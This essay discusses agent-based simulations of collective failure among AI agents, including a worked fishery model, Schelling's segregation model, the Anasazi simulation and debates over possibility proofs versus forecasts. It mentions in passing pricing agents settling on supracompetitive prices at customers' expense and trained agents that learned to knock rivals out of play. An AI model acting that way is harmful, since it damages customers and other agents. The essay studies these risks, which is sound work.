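# Agent-based models of AI collective failure as possibility proofs and as forecasts

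## Agent-based models and two ways to read a simulated collapse

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation in which many agents act and interact by stated rules while a researcher observes how the whole system behaves. Ecologists use ABMs to study animal populations, epidemiologists to study outbreaks, and economists to study markets. Researchers now also build them with AI agents, because companies are using more and more of these agents and the agents will have to deal with one another.

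Simulated populations sometimes fail together, for example by emptying a lake they all fish from or settling on high prices that nobody told them to charge. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that one population of ten agents died out during a fifteen-day run of Emergence World, a simulated town of AI agents.

We can read a result like that as showing that a certain kind of failure can happen, or as estimating how likely the failure is once similar agents are deployed. A model small enough to work out on paper can show how much these readings differ, but we first need to define some terms.

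### Agents, environment, rules, settings, runs

Macal (2018), in *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, lists three elements of a typical model: the agents, the relationships that determine which agents interact, and the environment. Each agent has a state, such as its wealth or its position on a map, and rules for how to act on what it senses. No central authority directs it. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, in which agents on a grid move house whenever too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a modest preference for neighbours from their own group can produce sharply separated blocks, although none of the model's rules refer to blocks.

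The researcher also sets the number of agents, the size of the grid and the strength of the preference. A run is one execution of the program with one choice of these settings. Axtell (2000), in *Why Agents?*, an early survey of the method, says that to "solve" a model, a researcher only has to run it, which means creating the population, letting the agents interact and monitoring what happens. Most models also involve some chance, for instance in the order in which agents act. The program simulates this with a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same settings can produce a different history with a different seed, so researchers run the program many times and report the spread of results.

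### Who writes the behaviour

Studies of AI populations use three kinds of agent. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) traces how economists moved from one to the next.

With hand-programmed agents, an expert writes the decision rule directly ("catch 12 tons a month"), which has the great advantage of making everything traceable. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares hand-programmed and language-model agents in the same simulated environment. Within a run, all the hand-programmed agents had the same numerical preferences for producing and attacking, so any difference between settings could be traced to those numbers. The language-model agents had no comparable numbers.

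Trained agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. The programmer writes the reward and the learning procedure, then observes what behaviour results.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with memory and tools. The researcher describes the situation in words, and the program converts the model's reply into a move. *Eco3S* (2026) points out that such agents need no reward signal and no long training in the simulated world. They rely instead on what the model learned in its original training. The drawback is that nobody wrote the agent's decision rule, so researchers can't find it by reading the code.

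In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) changed just one agent in Schelling's model, having it pass descriptions of its neighbours to a language model, which sorted them into similar and different. Small language models failed simple cases or called the wrong function. Larger ones passed, and the share of contented agents then developed just as in the original, though the simulation took far more computing time. This is reassuring evidence that the technical connection works, but it is weak evidence about anything else, including how much the kind of agent matters, because one agent in roughly 320 could hardly have changed the outcome.

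### Collective failure

A collective failure is a bad outcome that arises from how agents interact, so testing each agent alone may not reveal it. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes a clear case of simulated collapse. Trained agents gathered apples in a small video-game world. Apples grew back faster where more uncollected apples stood nearby, and a patch that the agents stripped bare never recovered within that episode. One agent learning on its own found an efficient and sustainable way to harvest. A group of agents, each learning independently, did well for about 900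 episodes, mostly because they were still bad at gathering. Once they became good at it, they stripped the map in every episode, and at the low point they gathered less than half of what they had gathered when they moved at random.

The solo test used a smaller map, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the mechanism is fairly clear. As each agent got better at its own task, the group got poorer. The group began to recover around episode 1,500, after the agents learned to temporarily remove one another from play with a "time-out beam", which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. If training had stopped at episode 1,200, the results would have shown only the collapse.

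Whether an outcome is bad depends on whose interests are considered. When pricing agents drift into charging above competitive prices, the firms that own them profit at their customers' expense. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, still counts this as a failure, alongside errors that spread from agent to agent and populations that use up a shared resource. The main reason to simulate populations is that, as the study argues, nobody can identify such failures by examining the agents individually.

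### Possibility proofs and forecasts

A possibility proof is a simulation result showing that a given mechanism can produce a given failure under at least one set of assumptions. In the apple game, for example, the combination of many fast harvesters and a resource that stops growing back once it is gone is enough to produce the collapse. Modellers call this property generative sufficiency.

A forecast is a statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, of what will happen in the world or how probable it is, within a stated time and under stated conditions. For example, "There is a one-in-five chance that purchasing agents will exhaust this exchange's supply of computing time within a year of its opening." This forecast has a target, which is the real system we use the simulation to learn about, and a date by which someone can check it.

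A possibility proof has no date or probability, but simulation papers do contain probabilities, often to a decimal place.

### Five agents and one lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulated fishery that several later teams have reused. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and whatever they leave behind doubles, up to the limit of 100. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, writes the same dynamics as an equation. With the limit fixed at 100 it reads:

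Sₜ₊₁ = min(100, 2 × max(0, Sₜ − Hₜ))

Sₜ is the stock at the start of month t and Hₜ is the total catch that month. Both papers used language-model agents. We can replace them with very simple hand-programmed agents that catch the same amount every month, whatever happens.

If each takes 10, the group removes 50 and the remaining 50 doubles to 100. The lake is then full again, and the cycle can repeat forever.

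If each agent takes 12, the group removes 60, and the remaining 40 doubles to 80. The next month they remove 60 again, and the remaining 20 doubles to 40. In the third month they try to take 60, but the lake holds only 40, so they empty it.

The simulation shows that modest overuse, a fifth above the sustainable catch, can cause collapse, which makes it a complete possibility proof. The program contains no greed, deception or misunderstanding, so collapse can happen without them.

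If each agent takes h tons a month, with h above 10, the gap between the stock and a full lake doubles each month and grows by another 10 × (h − 10) tons. At 12 tons, the gap goes 0, 20, 60. At 10.1 tons, it goes 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, and the fish run out in the seventh month. Ten tons per agent is therefore the largest fixed catch the lake can sustain, and any excess, however small, eventually empties it.

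### Three probabilities from one program

Now suppose a researcher wants the probability of collapse. She simulates many populations. For each one, she draws a catch uniformly from a range, and all five agents take that same fixed catch.

With a range of 5.5 to 10.5 tons, a tenth of the range lies above 10, so 10% of populations eventually collapse. The share rises to 50% with a range of 7.5 to 12.5 tons and to 90% with a range of 9.5 to 14.5 tons.

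She changed only the range across the three experiments. The lake, the doubling and the limit stayed the same, and so did the proof that overuse can empty the lake. As Axtell describes it, the output of such a model is a fixed function of a random input, so specifying the function and the distribution of the input already determines the distribution of the output. Running the program computes that distribution. To say which range is right, she would need to know how much agents in the target actually catch, which she can't learn from more runs.

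The figure depends on other unstated choices besides the range. Suppose each of the five agents draws its catch separately, and the population collapses if the catches total more than 50.

| Range of catches (tons) | Collapse if all five agents share one draw | Collapse if each agent draws separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 10.5 | 10% | 0.03% (1 in 3,840) |
| 7.5 to 12.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 9.5 to 14.5 | 90% | 99.97% |

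In the top row, lighter fishers usually offset a heavy one, unless all five are copies of one another. Copies are a realistic worry with AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) considers many agents that run on one underlying model, and concludes that the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. A simulation that gets each agent right on average can still misestimate the probability of collapse by a factor of several hundred if it gets the similarity between agents wrong.

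More elaborate agents also have this problem, but their inputs are harder to see. For trained agents, one input is the learning procedure. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) put up to 200 learners in the same fishery and had each one update its estimates only after rounds in which everyone had made the same choice. Such an agent compares "we all take 10" with "we all take 12", but never learns how well it does by taking 12 while the others take less. These agents sustained the fishery with equal catches, and the standard learning methods in the comparison did worse.

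With language-model agents, the inputs include the choice of model and every word of the instructions. Across their fishery and two similar scenarios, Piatti and colleagues recorded survival rates from 0% for most models to 53% for the best. Those models are long out of date, and Rehm used eight newer ones in a version of the fishery where each agent also needs seven tons a month to stay in the game. When the lake could comfortably feed everyone, every agent survived all twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs. The figure was 75% when the agents could pass binding laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

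Each number is an average over eight models that Rehm selected and weighted equally, under one set of prompts, so neither is the chance that AI agents will preserve a commons. Someone who used only the best of the eight models, or only the worst, would see a different range of results.

### One failing run, many safe runs

One failing run of the lake model is enough to show that failure is possible within the model. Axtell calls each run a sufficiency theorem, because if program A produces result R, the run establishes "R if A". This holds even when the model uses random numbers. Epstein (2006) points out in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* that a computer generates those numbers by a deterministic procedure, so every run is still a deduction from its starting point.

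Safe runs do not prove a general claim of safety. Marks (2012) argues in *Analysis and synthesis* that simulation can disprove a general claim by finding conditions under which it fails, but in general cannot prove one. A single collapse at 12 tons refutes "slight overuse is harmless". The claim "this lake never collapses" would still be false after a million safe runs with catches between 5.5 and 9.5 tons, or after any number of runs at 10.1 tons that stopped after six months.

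Marks allows one exception, when the space of possible conditions is small enough to search completely. With fixed catches in whole tons from 0 to 20, there are 21 cases, which a researcher could run in an afternoon. But if five agents each choose a new catch every month for a year, there are about 10⁷⁹ possible sequences of choices. Algebra showed that 10 tons is safe in the fixed-catch lake, and nobody has algebra of that kind for a language model.

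Safe runs still put an upper limit on how often the failure occurs, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but the limit is looser than one might expect. Piatti and colleagues and Rehm both ran each model five times in each condition. A failure that occurs in one run in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five independent runs. Even with 300 runs, a failure that occurs in one run in a hundred has about a 5% chance of not appearing.

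The failing run shows only what the program as written can do, bugs included. Axtell warns of artefacts, which are results that a careless reader takes for findings but that come from some quirk of the code, such as a fixed order in which the agents act. The run also shows only what is possible for agents like those in the model. The fixed-catch agents keep taking 12 tons as the lake empties, but real fishers or a good language model might notice the decline.

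When a population of simulated AI agents collapses, do we learn only that AI agents outside the simulation can fail this way, or also how likely they are to do so?

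## What producing a phenomenon in a simulation proves

Social scientists were arguing about simulated collapses long before anyone used language models in them. They mostly wanted to explain the past. They asked, for instance, whether a modeller whose simulated households leave a valley much as real households once did has explained why the real ones left. Anyone who cites a simulated failure of AI agents as evidence relies on some answer to that question.

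### Growing a pattern from local rules

Joshua Epstein called his approach generative social science. It starts from any large-scale regularity, such as a price level, a norm or a settlement pattern, and seeks to show how many different agents could have brought it about with only local information and nobody in charge. To find out, Epstein places a population in an environment, gives it simple rules and lets it run. If the regularity appears, he has "grown" it. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", and he also writes it in logical notation:

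∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Generating a pattern is necessary for explaining how it arose, but Epstein rejects the claim that it is sufficient. Rules that generate a pattern are only a "candidate explanation", and possibly a weak one.

His example of a weak one is Barnsley's fern, a picture that a computer draws by repeatedly applying a few geometrical transformations. The finished picture looks very much like the black spleenwort, a real fern. But the program draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a chunk of root, then returns to the tip. No plant grows that way, but someone who saw only the finished picture could not tell that it was drawn in that order.

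Economists often prove that a social arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by being the only one to change. This explains why a society would stay in that arrangement, but not how it got there, which is why Epstein insists on growing a phenomenon in a simulation.

Axtell describes a run as a sufficiency theorem, "R if A". It shows that model A is enough to produce result R, but models B or C might produce R too. Epstein accepts that when several sets of rules fit equally well, researchers have to find out which is the most believable, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. He calls this "an embarrassment of riches" and thinks most social sciences would be lucky to have the problem.

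Marchionni and Ylikoski (2013), in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, call the motto overstated even as a necessary condition, since people explained social phenomena before they had these models. They prefer a counter-slogan from the sociologists Macy and Flache, that you haven't explained a thing if you don't know how you grew it. Finding that out requires systematically varying the assumptions to see which ones matter, as well as producing the outcome. Marchionni and Ylikoski's example is a simulation of the Marseille fish market in which buyers became loyal to particular sellers and prices stayed uneven, as in the real market. The modellers varied only one condition, so they had a proof of possibility but little idea which assumptions produced the result.

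Algebra was enough for this second task in the fixed-catch lake, but with language-model agents someone has to change the wording, the model and the rules one at a time.

### Schelling's line of stars and zeros

Schelling's segregation model is the standard possibility proof, and its first version needs no computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) places 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line in random order. Each one counts as content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own kind. Those near the ends have fewer neighbours. Any that are not content move to a place where they meet this condition.

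This preference is mild enough that a perfectly mixed population can satisfy it. If the line is bent into a ring and stars and zeros alternate all the way round, everyone has exactly four like neighbours out of eight, so nobody would ever move.

In Schelling's random line, however, 26 of the 70 are discontented at the start. The first thirteen places look like this:

`0+000++0+00++`

Now go from left to right and let each discontented member squeeze in at the nearest spot where it would be content. The first three to move are all stars. After they have moved, the same thirteen places look like this:

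`00000++++00++`

Three moves have turned a mixed stretch into a block of five zeros and a block of four stars. They have also changed the number of like neighbours for everyone nearby. The zero just to the right of the new block of stars began with three like neighbours and now has two, so it has more reason to leave. When it moves, it changes that number for its old and new neighbours, and any of them who then move change it for others. The population ends up far more separated than any of its members required. In Schelling's summary, there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

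Mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, given this rule for moving and a random start, but the ring shows that such preferences don't make segregation inevitable.

Schelling is careful about whether real cities became segregated this way. He leaves out organised exclusion, whether legal or illegal, and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he allows that his own subject might rank third in importance behind those two. He also warns that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America actually began. The entry gives no argument for this, and it goes further than Schelling would. The two positions are still compatible, because a process can be capable of producing segregation even if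 actual segregation began in another way.

The warning about motives also applies to AI populations. If a group of pricing agents settles on high prices, an investigator can't conclude from the prices alone that any agent was trying to raise them.

### A real valley

Unlike Schelling's model, the Artificial Anasazi model was meant to match a particular place, Long House Valley in northern Arizona. The Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, lived there from about AD 800 until they abandoned the valley around 1300. A team that included Epstein and Axtell reconstructed the valley's environment from tree rings and other physical evidence, estimated how much maize each of five kinds of farmland could have produced each year, and then added artificial households.

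Every simulated year, each household harvests, compares the harvest with what it needs, and decides whether to stay or farm elsewhere. Households also split and die out. The team took lifespans, food needs and storage capacity from studies of historic Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers. They chose decision rules that seemed anthropologically plausible.

Grüne-Yanoff (2007) describes two versions of the project in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*. In the first, from 1999, the households were nearly identical. The simulated population rose and fell in roughly the right way but was much too large, and it collapsed too early when the team adjusted the households to shrink it. In 2002 the team let households differ in fertility, lifespan and harvest, and searched for the ranges that best fit the archaeological record. The best run matches the real history fairly well,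 but it has too many people early on, and some households are still in the valley after 1300, when the real valley was empty.

The team tuned the model to the population record, so a good match to that record is weaker evidence than it looks. The mismatch at the end may be more informative. The team concluded from it that the environment alone may not have driven everyone out, and that something else must have pushed or pulled the last people away. This conclusion follows Epstein's motto, since rules that fail to grow the abandonment cannot explain it. But Epstein acknowledges in a footnote that a failed run doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. If the simulated households had given up a little sooner, bad harvests alone might have emptied the valley.

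### Nobody can check the households

Grüne-Yanoff argues that the project does not explain what happened in the valley. He contrasts it with a simulated car crash, in which engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the material in each one, and use well-confirmed laws of mechanics to calculate how the force travels. They can therefore trace what caused the simulated windscreen to break. The household rules are not based on comparable measurements or laws. Their fit to the record adds little support, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. The team got similar results when it simulated individuals instead of households.

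Other support for the rules is hard to find. Nobody can observe the people of the valley, and they left no documents about how they made decisions. Living societies are a doubtful guide, because small farming societies differ widely in how they help, cooperate and share. An experiment tests behaviour only in the situation that the experimenter sets up, but the model applies the same rules when settlers enter an empty valley, when the valley is crowded, when it slowly declines and when disaster comes. Researchers who tested people in every relevant situation would already have learned whatever they wanted from the simulation.

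The fallback is to call the model a potential explanation, but Grüne-Yanoff asks why anyone should care about potential explanations. Two or three possible histories would be useful, since evidence might decide between them. With thousands, researchers would still have all the work of finding out which one happened. Epstein calls this abundance an embarrassment of riches, but Grüne-Yanoff sees it as a problem.

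A simulation that rests on a false assumption can still provide what Grüne-Yanoff calls a potential functional explanation, which identifies a job that something in the system has to do without identifying what does it. For example, an early climate simulation used six basic physical equations and behaved realistically for about four weeks, after which its winds became chaotic. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the atmosphere never loses kinetic energy, which is false, because friction turns some of that energy into heat. The repaired model therefore can't be a true account of causes, but it still shows that something in the real atmosphere, or several things together, must be damping the instabilities.

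He denies the Anasazi model even this status, because it lacks whatever factor led people to abandon the valley. He also would not accept just any addition that produced the exodus. For example, a rule that each group of emigrants draws a larger group after it would come close to restating what needed explaining.

The idea works quite well for the lake. For the lake to collapse, something has to keep catches high while the stock falls. In the simple model, a fixed habit does this. In a real population of AI agents, the cause could be an out-of-date reading of the stock, a target that someone set in advance, or an instruction to finish the task whatever the consequences. Anyone worried about the failure can look for these causes.

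### The reply from mechanisms

Corinna Elsenbroich, who works on social simulation, replied that Grüne-Yanoff's standard would rule out causal explanation across the social sciences. Historians and economists also work with incomplete data and untested assumptions about behaviour, so these problems aren't unique to agent-based models.

Elsenbroich proposed a different standard, taken from Machamer, Darden and Craver's philosophical account of mechanisms. On this account, an explanation identifies the relevant entities and activities and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. It can be partial. In Schelling's model, the agents' preferences cause them to move, and the moves cause the clustering. This is part of a causal explanation even though many other things drive real segregation. She also thought the climate comparison was unfair, because the climate modellers knowingly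 put in something false, while the Anasazi team only left things out.

Elsenbroich is right that a complete causal history is too much to demand. But Grüne-Yanoff had already considered asking for a mechanism instead. He worried that the definition of a mechanism is so broad that every history the simulation can generate would qualify, so it does not help in choosing between them. On Elsenbroich's account, the Anasazi model is the right kind of thing to be an explanation, but whether it is the correct one still depends on evidence about the households, of which there is very little.

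Modellers can test AI agents directly, whereas the artificial households stand in for people who died centuries ago. If a company plans to deploy a language model, researchers can put that same model into the simulated fishery and observe how it behaves in a good year, a bad year and a disaster. Grüne-Yanoff's objection that enough experiments would make the simulation pointless is much weaker here, because running the simulation is a way of doing the experiments.

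A result from a simulation may still not hold in deployment, where the agent will have different instructions and tools, and real money may be at stake. The deployed agent may also soon change. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that companies change their models and the models' hidden instructions without announcing it.

### Logically possible, or possible here

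Saying that a simulated outcome "could happen" can mean several things. *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja, 2022) classifies models by what they represent. Some represent a real phenomenon. Others represent a real-world possibility, meaning what would happen in an actual system if someone changed part of it. For example, planners use a set of models called UrbanSim to try out transport investments. Many simple models represent only a logical possibility. Their outcomes follow from their assumptions, but nobody yet knows whether any interesting real situation resembles them.

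Each kind supports a different claim. Call the outcome p, the proposed cause q and the background conditions c.

| Claim | What the researcher knows about the conditions |
|---|---|
| How-actually: "p because q, given c" | Which conditions matter, and that they hold in the target |
| Causal how-possibly: "it is causally possible that p because q, given c" | Which conditions matter, but perhaps not whether they hold |
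| Opaque how-possibly: "it is logically possible that p because q" | Perhaps neither |

Šešelja's example is a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Simulated scientists choose between two hypotheses, one of which is better. Each works on the hypothesis that looks better to them and shares the results with colleagues. Zollman found that a community where everyone shares results with everyone can do worse than one where each scientist shares them with only two neighbours. When everyone is connected, a few misleading early results reach the whole community at once and can lead it to give up on the better hypothesis.

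At first the model supported only the weakest claim in the table, that too much communication could in principle harm science. Rosenstock and colleagues then varied the settings and found the effect in only a small part of the range, where the two hypotheses were almost equally good, the community was small and each round produced little data. When other researchers changed some of the simplifying assumptions, the effect disappeared. The remaining claim, about small groups working on hard problems, is much narrower and more useful, because someone can check whether a given research field is like that.

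Under a strict reading of Šešelja's definition, the fixed-catch lake supports a causal how-possibly claim, because the conditions for collapse are known exactly. Those conditions probably hold almost nowhere, since the lake's agents never react to anything. Using language models as the agents makes the fishery far more lifelike but the causal claim more opaque, because nobody knows which words in the prompt, or which features of the model, the outcome depends on.

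Many of the AI failures that people simulate have not happened yet. Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues write in *Modeling the Possible* (2025) that philosophers have mostly treated how-possibly models as a step towards how-actually explanations, and have neglected their use for exploring things that never occurred. A model of a future collapse has no archaeological record to match, so a modeller can only check its parts, such as how the agents behave when supplies run low, how fast the resource recovers and which agents can see one another's actions.

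### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues turn much of this philosophy into a checklist for simulations with language-model agents. They describe a model as having four parts, M = (S, T, I, E). S is the simulation. T is the target phenomenon, which the modeller has to define precisely enough to tell whether it occurred. I is the intent, which includes a hypothesis about the cause and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world. E is evidence that bears on the other three.

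A model gains a level with each addition after the first. The order matters because, without a target and a hypothesis, nothing connects the evidence to the model's output. The following example shows how a model of an imaginary collapse could move up the levels, using a firm whose AI agents all draw on a shared pool of computing time.

| Level | What the modeller has | The simulated collapse |
|---|---|---|
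| 0, toy model | S | Fifty agents share a pool while the team watches to see what happens. One day the pool runs dry. |
| 1, phenomenal model | S, T | The team defines collapse as a pool below 5% of capacity for a simulated week, and shows that the agents produce it. |
| 2, how-possibly model | S, T, I | The team proposes that agents book extra time whenever they see a queue, and states which real agents, queues and budgets the simulated ones represent. |
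| 3, plausible model | S, T, I, E | The team takes booking rates from the firm's logs, and finds that hiding the queue from the agents prevents the collapse. |

At Level 1, the team can't tell whether hiding the queue would help, because the collapse might come from the prompts, the size of the pool or the order in which agents act. Zhao and colleagues complain that researchers often test interventions on simulations that merely reproduce a pattern, even though such tests require knowing what caused the pattern.

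On one scale for ranking simulations, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, is at Level 0. An imaginary benchmark of language models playing games is at Level 1, Schelling's model is at Level 2 and the Artificial Anasazi is at Level 3. At a further level, Ω, which is unreachable, no doubt would remain that the simulated mechanism is the real one.

A model that Grüne-Yanoff did not accept even as a potential explanation can still reach Level 3, because the checklist mainly records whether evidence exists and whether it bears on the hypothesis. A model with good data on soil and rainfall can reach Level 3 even if its decision rules are guesses. Zhao and colleagues concede that Level 3 needs finer distinctions.

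Reviewers have also had trouble agreeing on a level. In an early trial, two reviewers independently rated 15 published simulations. Their agreement was 0.207, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the papers received a 3 from one reviewer and a 0 from the other. After the team clarified the guidelines and had the reviewers score agents and whole simulations separately, agreement reached 0.503 for the agents but only 0.255 for the simulations. The team then turned the scale into the present checklist, which is useful for deciding what to ask about a paper, but the resulting score should not be treated as a measurement.

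Part of the disagreement came from a confusion in the papers, several of which treated evidence that an individual agent worked well as evidence about the population. One showed that agents could share news in line with their personalities and friendships, and cited this as support for its account of how fake news spreads. The same mistake with the fishery simulation would be to conclude that the simulated collapse is realistic because each agent can correctly calculate how fast the fish stock recovers.

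The levels measure progress towards explanation, not forecasting ability. A barometer helps predict storms without causing them, and Zhao and colleagues allow that a Level 1 model might likewise forecast well on platforms similar to the one it simulates, as long as someone can check it against observed outcomes. They suggest a separate scale for predictive models. A collapse simulated at Level 3 may have a well-supported mechanism but no estimated probability. Epstein's later essay "Why Model?" lists many purposes for a model besides prediction.

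### Is possibility cheap?

A programmer can make a simulation produce any outcome. Adding the line "in month three, set the stock to zero" to the fishery model guarantees that the stock collapses. Formally, this result is as valid a sufficiency theorem as any other.

Prompts make it easier to force a result in a simulation and harder to spot that it was forced. If the instructions push the agents to take as much as possible, a collapse may show little more than that the agents followed instructions. Zhao and colleagues accept such a prompt at Level 1, but for a claim about causes they want the modeller to say whether the prompt represents something real or is only there to force the result. Audits of published simulations look for prompts that force the result.

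The problem can arise without anyone cheating. In *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach*, Davis describes modellers adjusting rules and outcomes to each other until something interesting appears, and he regards this openness as a strength of the method. With this much freedom, interesting outcomes will turn up. Suppose one setting in twenty leads to collapse, and a researcher tries sixty independently chosen settings. She has about a 95% chance of finding at least one collapse. That collapse is a valid possibility proof, but if she reports only that one, her readers learn nothing about the other fifty-nine settings.

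A research field can accumulate possibility proofs for decades without finding much empirical use for them. One example is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold's complaint that thirty years of simulating it had produced almost no successful empirical applications. He says that modellers, when challenged, tended to call their work exploratory without saying where the exploration was supposed to end.

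The value of a possibility proof depends on what people believed beforehand. Nobody doubted that a programmer could delete the simulated fish, so a program that does it changes nobody's mind. But someone looking at a sharply divided city might conclude that its residents must strongly dislike living near one another. Schelling's model of stars and zeros shows that such a division can arise without strong dislike, and it uses no data about cities.

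One similar belief about AI is that a population of agents can only go badly wrong if some of them are malicious, defective or badly instructed. The fixed-catch lake is a counterexample. Another is that making each agent better at its job makes the group better off. The trained apple gatherers are a counterexample to that, because they learned to gather without making the group better off. Someone who has read about overfishing may never have held either belief, and would then learn less from these models.

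A theorem of the form "R if A" rules out more when A assumes less. A simulated lake that collapses when every agent takes a fifth too much is a stronger result than one that collapses when agents are ordered to plunder it, because the second leaves open the possibility that the lake collapses only when agents have bad orders. The best possibility proofs therefore tend to use unremarkable agents, which is also a reason to read the prompts before the results.

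Suppose a company argues that its fifty purchasing agents need no testing as a group because each one has passed its own tests. This argument assumes that agents which are safe alone are always safe together, and the lake simulation is a counterexample. The company's agents might still be safe together, but that is a claim about these particular agents, which the company can test by running all fifty together with a shrinking supply.

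## Whether a model must predict to be worth building

A company that runs its fifty purchasing agents together and sees them fail will want to know whether and when the deployed agents will fail. People constantly ask modellers for predictions like this. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, complains that people assume prediction is the goal as soon as anyone presents a model. He lists sixteen other reasons to build one.

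He also points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but an unwritten one whose assumptions nobody can inspect. When people ask whether he can validate his model, he likes to ask whether they can validate theirs. A manager who feels sure that fifty well-tested agents will be fine together is also relying on a model she has never checked.

### Sixteen other reasons

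The first reason on Epstein's list is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, he says, but does not let anyone predict when and where the next one will happen. Evolution explains how new species arise, but biologists cannot even predict next year's flu strain. He considers the Artificial Anasazi model explanatory too, but would not insist that it is predictive.

Four of the other reasons bear directly on collective failure.

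One reason to build a model, apart from prediction, is to guide data collection. Physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed. In the lake model, how closely the agents' catches move together can alone change the probability of collapse several hundredfold. This suggests that an investigator worried about a shared resource should measure that before reading the agents' messages, where she might otherwise start.

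Another reason to build a model is to show the core dynamics of a system. The standard epidemic equations are wrong in detail about every real epidemic, but students still learn from them that an outbreak needs a minimum supply of susceptible people, which is the idea behind herd immunity. The lake model also has a threshold, at ten tons per boat. No real fishery has exactly that threshold, but for many resources that regrow, the effects of slight overharvesting can compound.

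Models can also bound outcomes. If each of the five agents takes a fixed catch between 10.1 and 12 tons, the lake empties no earlier than the third month and no later than the seventh. Relying on these bounds doesn't require knowing the exact catch, but it does require knowing that the range is right and that the agents won't change their behaviour as the fish run out.

The last reason on the list is to reveal that something apparently simple is complex, or the reverse. In Schelling's model, the agents' mild preference for similar neighbours looks simple, but few people would guess the pattern it produces. Conversely, a failed run with language-model agents may produce thousands of messages full of promises and accusations, when the agents simply took more of the resource than grew back.

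The remaining eleven are to suggest analogies, discover new questions, promote a scientific habit of mind, identify the main uncertainties, offer options in a crisis, demonstrate trade-offs, test how robust a prevailing theory is, expose accepted views that conflict with the data, train practitioners, discipline policy debate and educate the public.

Epstein does not oppose prediction, and he thinks it may well be feasible, particularly for statistical regularities such as the distribution of epidemic sizes.

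### The case that good explanations predict

Three months later, Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same examples. They argue that in each one the explanation is strong "just insofar as it can make predictions". Plate tectonics, for example, predicts and explains roughly where earthquakes happen, but it can neither predict nor explain why a quake of a given strength hits a given town on a given day.

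Their argument draws on the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1948 symmetry thesis. Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and starting conditions, and that predicting it means making the same derivation before it happens.

Thompson and Derr think it is fair to demand predictions from agent-based models, because good ones make them. Their example is a variant of Schelling's model in which a town that is half black and half white assigns homes at random, and any unhappy family is randomly assigned another. Suppose people mind only when they are isolated among the other group. The few families who land in that position move, and the town drifts towards segregation. Now suppose that everyone wants to live among their own kind. Almost everyone is unhappy and moves, but ends up somewhere just as mixed. The model therefore predicts that integrated neighbourhoods will be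 full of intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated ones full of tolerant people who are slightly embarrassed to live there. Thompson and Derr suspect that research would confirm this, though they did none.

It is a bold prediction, but it depends heavily on the random reassignment. On Schelling's line of stars and zeros, those who move choose a place where they will be content, which gives intolerant movers a chance to find one another. Finding the most intolerant people in the most segregated streets would be evidence against random reassignment, but it would not undermine Schelling's main point.

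### Three things people mean by "predict"

In *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, published in the same issue of the journal, Troitzsch (2009) objected that both sides used "prediction" as if it had one meaning. He distinguished three: predicting which kinds of behaviour to expect from a type of system, which kind a particular system will show soon, and what state that system will reach. A prediction of the state can be an expected value with a margin of error, as in a weather forecast, or an exact value, as in the timing of an eclipse.

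For simulated failures, three senses matter most:

| Sense | Example | What the modeller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pattern | If every agent takes a fixed catch above ten tons, the lake eventually empties. | The rules |
| Probability | There is a one-in-five chance that agents on this exchange will exhaust its computing time within a year. | The rules, and how the inputs vary in the target |
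| Dated event | The exchange will run out of computing time on 3 March. | The rules, and the target's present state in detail |

When Epstein denies that explanation implies prediction, his examples are dated events, whereas Thompson and Derr defend something much closer to a conditional pattern. Most of their disagreement disappears once we separate the two. Nobody in the exchange claims that geologists can say when the next earthquake will happen, and a good explanation supports conditional patterns. Epstein in particular has reason to accept this, because his own examples of how theory guides data collection (radio waves and the bending of light by gravity) are two of the most famous predictions in physics.

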